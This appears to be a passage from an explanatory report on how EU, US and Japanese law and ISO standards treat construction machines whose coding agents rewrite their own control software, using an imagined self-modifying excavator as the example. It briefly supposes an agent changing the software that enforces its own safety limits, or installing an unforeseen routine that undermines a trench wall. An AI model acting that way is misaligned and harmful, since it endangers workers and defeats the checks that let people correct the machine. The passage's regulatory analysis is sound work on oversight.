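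The manufacturer must also prevent any change to settings or rules, by the machine or an operator, that could lead to a hazardous situation. This expressly includes changes made during the learning phase. Because the rule covers even possible hazards, a change gate that lets through one dangerous routine in a thousand would probably not be enough unless something else, such as a protected core, kept that routine from doing harm. Under Annex III, however, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the design must come as close to it as possible.

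The regulation requires that it be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, but does not specify how. On an excavator, a technician might block further changes and restore the last approved version of its control code.

There are also rules on records:

- The machine has to collect evidence of any change to its installed software or configuration, legitimate or not.
- A log must show which versions of safety software were uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload.
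- A self-evolving machine has to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year.

National authorities can request the five-year log and the one-year data, but only to check that the machine complies. The five-year log does not cover digging code with no safety function. If a coding agent overwrote that code every evening, the machine would have to record each change but might not keep the old version. A careful manufacturer would keep every version anyway, because accident investigators need to know which program was running.

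An excavator that works with an empty cab counts as autonomous mobile machinery. It has to work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles around it, or both. It must send information and warnings to a remote supervisor, and it must not run when this supervision is switched off. The supervisor may use the supervision system only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. Approving a new digging routine would presumably require a separate connection.

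### Learned controllers under the old directive

The 2006 directive's section on control systems requires that faults and errors in logic do not lead to hazardous situations, and that parameters do not change in an uncontrolled way where this may be dangerous. It does not mention learning, so RoboSAPIENS researchers go too far when they write that the directive bars learned elements from control systems. In the preamble to the new regulation, the European Union describes machines that can learn as already on the market, and criticises the old law for leaving gaps.

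In practice, the effect on safety functions may have been close to a ban. A manufacturer who used a neural network to detect people had to show that its errors would not cause an accident, and there was no generally accepted way to do this.

### Substantial modification

Some changes after sale are so serious that whoever makes them takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to carry out a new conformity assessment. The European Union's regulation calls such a change a substantial modification. All of these conditions have to be met:

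- Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- As a result, the machine needs either new protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

A company that retrofits an ordinary excavator to work without an operator probably meets all four conditions. The original manufacturer did not plan for an empty cab, and the machine now needs sensors that can stop it. If so, the company legally becomes the manufacturer of the autonomous machine.

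The definition of substantial modification is less suited to changes that a machine makes to itself. A manufacturer who supplies an excavator with a coding agent has planned for new digging routines, so a routine of the expected kind is not a substantial modification, even if the agent writes one every day. The risk assessment has to include foreseeable hazards from these intended changes.

A dangerous routine that nobody foresaw may also fall outside the definition, because the obvious remedy is to delete it, which requires no new protective device. The regulation does not specify how detailed a plan has to be, either. A manufacturer who wrote only that the software "may improve itself" would hardly have foreseen that the look-again routine might undermine a trench wall.

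### Two excavators

Suppose a manufacturer offers the imaginary 12-ton excavator in two versions. In the first, a coding agent may rewrite the digging code, but a protected core with conventional, fixed software controls the exclusion zone and the emergency stop. In the second, the agent may also rewrite the software that recognises people and sets the size of the zone.

| Requirement | Agent rewrites digging code only | Agent also rewrites safety functions |
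|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Not needed | Needed for the self-evolving safety system |
| Task and movement limits | The core can enforce them | The agent might alter the software that enforces them |
| No changes that could create a hazard | The change gate and the core have to prevent them | Any weakening of the zone or of the detection software also has to be impossible |
| Records | Code changes, the core's decisions and updates to the core | The same, and probably every safety version that the agent writes |

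The manufacturer of the digging-only version can avoid a notified body only if the digging code is actually separate from the machine's safety functions. If that code is also the only software that steers the bucket around buried pipes, it arguably performs a safety function. The manufacturer would not be exempt just because the agent writes ordinary Python, since the agent itself was produced by machine learning.

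The other version probably could not be sold lawfully if the agent could make changes without restriction. The ban on hazardous changes applies even if a notified body has certified the machine. The manufacturer would have to limit the agent to changes that are known to be harmless, much as the permission table lets software enlarge the exclusion zone but not shrink it.

### What "self-evolving" means

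The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that recognises people and keeps training on site clearly qualifies. The dispute is over whether the term also covers networks whose weights are frozen before sale, as they are in most machine learning products.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that frozen networks count too. On this broad reading, the danger comes from learned behaviour that nobody programmed, regardless of when the learning took place. The preamble offers some support, because in recital 54 the European Union justifies outside assessment partly by the systems' opacity and dependence on data, and frozen networks have both characteristics. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by a law firm, also concludes that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions needs a notified body. Intertek has a commercial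 interest in this reading, which would bring more work to certifiers.

On the narrow reading, only a system that can still learn after sale is self-evolving. This reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. If every trained network counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning". Annex III also refers to a learning phase and to an intended evolution over the machine's life, neither of which makes much sense for a frozen network.

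Both sides can cite recital 55, which exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes certain automated functions that people programmed. A frozen network seems to meet the first condition because it can no longer learn, but it may fail the second because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense.

Although the narrow reading fits the rule's wording better, the broad reading fits the stated reasons for it. Following the broad reading takes time and money, but a manufacturer who follows the narrow one runs a greater risk, because it may turn out to have sold machines without a required certificate. The broad reading also has a safety drawback, since it gives manufacturers less reason to freeze their networks by putting a frozen network in the same category as one that retrains every night.

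Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a company that sells compliance software, reports that the European Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of an official guide on 5 November 2026. One chapter explains the five-year log but not the paragraph on changes during learning. The drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions or finished the text on autonomous mobile machines.

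In any case, the guide will not be binding, as the European Commission confirmed in April at the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Participants worried that existing standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. Manufacturers may therefore have to apply the rules in January without an agreed interpretation, and courts may ultimately decide what they mean.

### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct rules

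The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including some AI safety components. These were due to apply directly to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed this by moving machinery to another list in the Act. Products on that list, which include cars and aircraft according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, mostly follow their own sector's laws.

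The Commission now has to add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Monitoring and incident reports may be the most useful additions for robots that change themselves, because they could reveal problems in versions that no one outside the site has seen. Until standards for these requirements exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

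The argument for the move is that two laws covered the same risk. The maker of an excavator that uses a neural network to recognise people would have had to meet separate documentation and assessment requirements under each law. A single set of rules could also cover AI together with braking, stability and visibility, because the safety of the excavator's stop function depends on all of them.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. It points out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and argues that the change leaves the safeguards for machinery unsettled until August 2028. It also argues that standards cannot fill the gap, because they explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. It gives the example of a forklift that keeps no record of why its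 AI brake failed to recognise a colleague.

The unions' point about timing is weaker than it looks, because the same regulation postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then anyway. The Machinery Regulation also brings some protection from January, including outside assessment and records for self-evolving safety systems. But these records are for the authorities, so this law would give the forklift driver and the safety representative no right to see them. The unions' worry about what happens after 2028 is more serious, because the AI Act's own requirements will not apply in place of the Commission's if those arrive late or turn out weak.

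The dispute over "self-evolving" probably also affects which machines fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. An AI safety component is high-risk under the Act only if the product requires third-party assessment. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines do not let manufacturers avoid high-risk status by choosing self-assessment where the law offers a choice. But an ordinary excavator is in none of the listed categories, so its manufacturer can only use self-assessment. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", an excavator with a frozen network for recognising people would therefore not need a notified body in 2027 or have to meet the new AI requirements in 2028.

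### The United States and Japan

The United States has no general procedure for approving construction machines before they are sold. Federal law puts the main duty on employers. Under the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, they must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Federal construction rules also require competent people to inspect sites and equipment frequently. No federal workplace standard deals specifically with robots. Industry standards are voluntary, although inspectors can use them as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard.

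This approach avoids the question of when a modification becomes substantial, because the employer's duty is the same whichever program is running. The difficulty is that the duty covers only "recognised" hazards. The danger of a swinging excavator crushing someone is well known, but if a routine the machine wrote last night creates an unusual hazard, the employer may learn of it only from an accident.

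Japan relies more on keeping people and machines apart. In March 2024, its Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism published safety rules for automated construction. Under these rules, contractors set aside an area for automated machines and keep people out while the machines work. Binding workplace regulations already forbid employers to let workers go where a construction machine could hit them, unless someone is there to guide the machine.

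Separation protects people whether the machine's digging routine is good or bad, provided the machine cannot leave the area or alter its boundary. It does not protect workers who later climb into a trench that the machine has weakened. It also rules out jobs in which people and machines must work side by side. Bedrock Robotics, by contrast, says its excavators in the United States need no barriers. The EU accepts either an enclosed zone or detection of people.

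### ISO 10218 and ISO 17757

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, such as a factory cell. Industrial robots are reprogrammable by definition, so a new task program is normal under the standard. For safety functions, however, ISO 10218 draws on standards such as ISO 13849-1, which requires anyone who modifies safety software to analyse the effects, repeat the relevant checks, control who may make changes and keep a history of them. The 2025 edition also added cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who changes a safety setting can do as much damage as a fault.

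This division resembles the one between digging code and a protected core. However, the risk assessment for a robot cell assumes that the people who set it up know roughly what the robot will do, and they cannot know this if a coding agent invents new tasks or movements.

ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, so it suits an excavator better. The 2019 edition addresses the machine and the systems around it, including positioning, perception, navigation, communications and remote supervision. It relies on the companies that supply and combine these systems to assess the risks and verify the result. They can do this when a new software version arrives every few months, but it would be very demanding if the machine wrote a new routine every shift.

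Neither standard provides a procedure for approving control code that a machine has written itself. In the EU, an independent notified body must assess self-evolving safety systems whichever standards the manufacturer follows.

### Approving a plan for changes in advance

Medical device regulation is a possible model. In the United States, a company that significantly changes the AI in a device usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a later change follows the plan, the company does not need a new application.

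A plan for the excavator might allow new digging routines built from approved movements, at bucket speeds up to 1.5 m/s and at least two metres from any trench wall that people will work beside. The protocol could require proof that each routine stays within the speed limit, a set number of runs on the digital twin and a first trial on open ground. It would also specify which results lead to rejection.

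This model is hard to apply to construction machines that rewrite their own code. Reviewers can judge a plan only if it describes the changes specifically enough to test, and a plan that lets the agent write any routine it finds useful is too vague. A company that makes software for reading X-rays can test every version on the same stored images, with known diagnoses. Digging routines can't be tested on a stored collection in this way, because the soil's response depends on what the new routine does. The United States also has no counterpart to the FDA that could approve such a plan for construction machines.

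Article 43 of the AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if its provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Commission does not have to carry this article over into the Machinery Regulation, but that regulation's own exemption for foreseen or planned changes could serve the same purpose. However, no one outside the company has to review the plan for changes to digging code, and outside review is the main protection in the FDA's system.

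### Who answers for harm

A robot is not a legal person, so a person or company has to answer for the changes it makes. In the EU, the manufacturer will usually be responsible if the machine's design allowed that kind of change. By signing the declaration of conformity, the manufacturer took responsibility for a machine that was supposed to prevent hazardous changes.

Claims for compensation fall under a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour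 should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

For excavators sold before that date, the older rules from 1985 still apply. They let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. A manufacturer could try this defence if the excavator wrote the faulty routine a year after its sale. The injured person could reply that the design was defective from the start because it allowed the excavator to install such a routine.

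The contractor that runs the site may also be responsible. If its staff gave the coding agent a technician's password or switched off the change gate, they altered the machine in a way the manufacturer had not planned. If this amounted to a substantial modification, the contractor would take on the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation. Otherwise, it would still have its duties as an employer. In the United States, workers' compensation generally prevents injured employees from suing their employer, so they may instead sue the manufacturer or the company that installed the autonomous system. The rules for these suits differ between states.

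Whoever is sued, the outcome of a claim may depend on whether anyone can reconstruct what the machine did. Under the new directive, EU courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if a company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. An injured worker generally has three years to bring a claim, but the Machinery Regulation requires the excavator to keep the data on its safety decisions for only one year.
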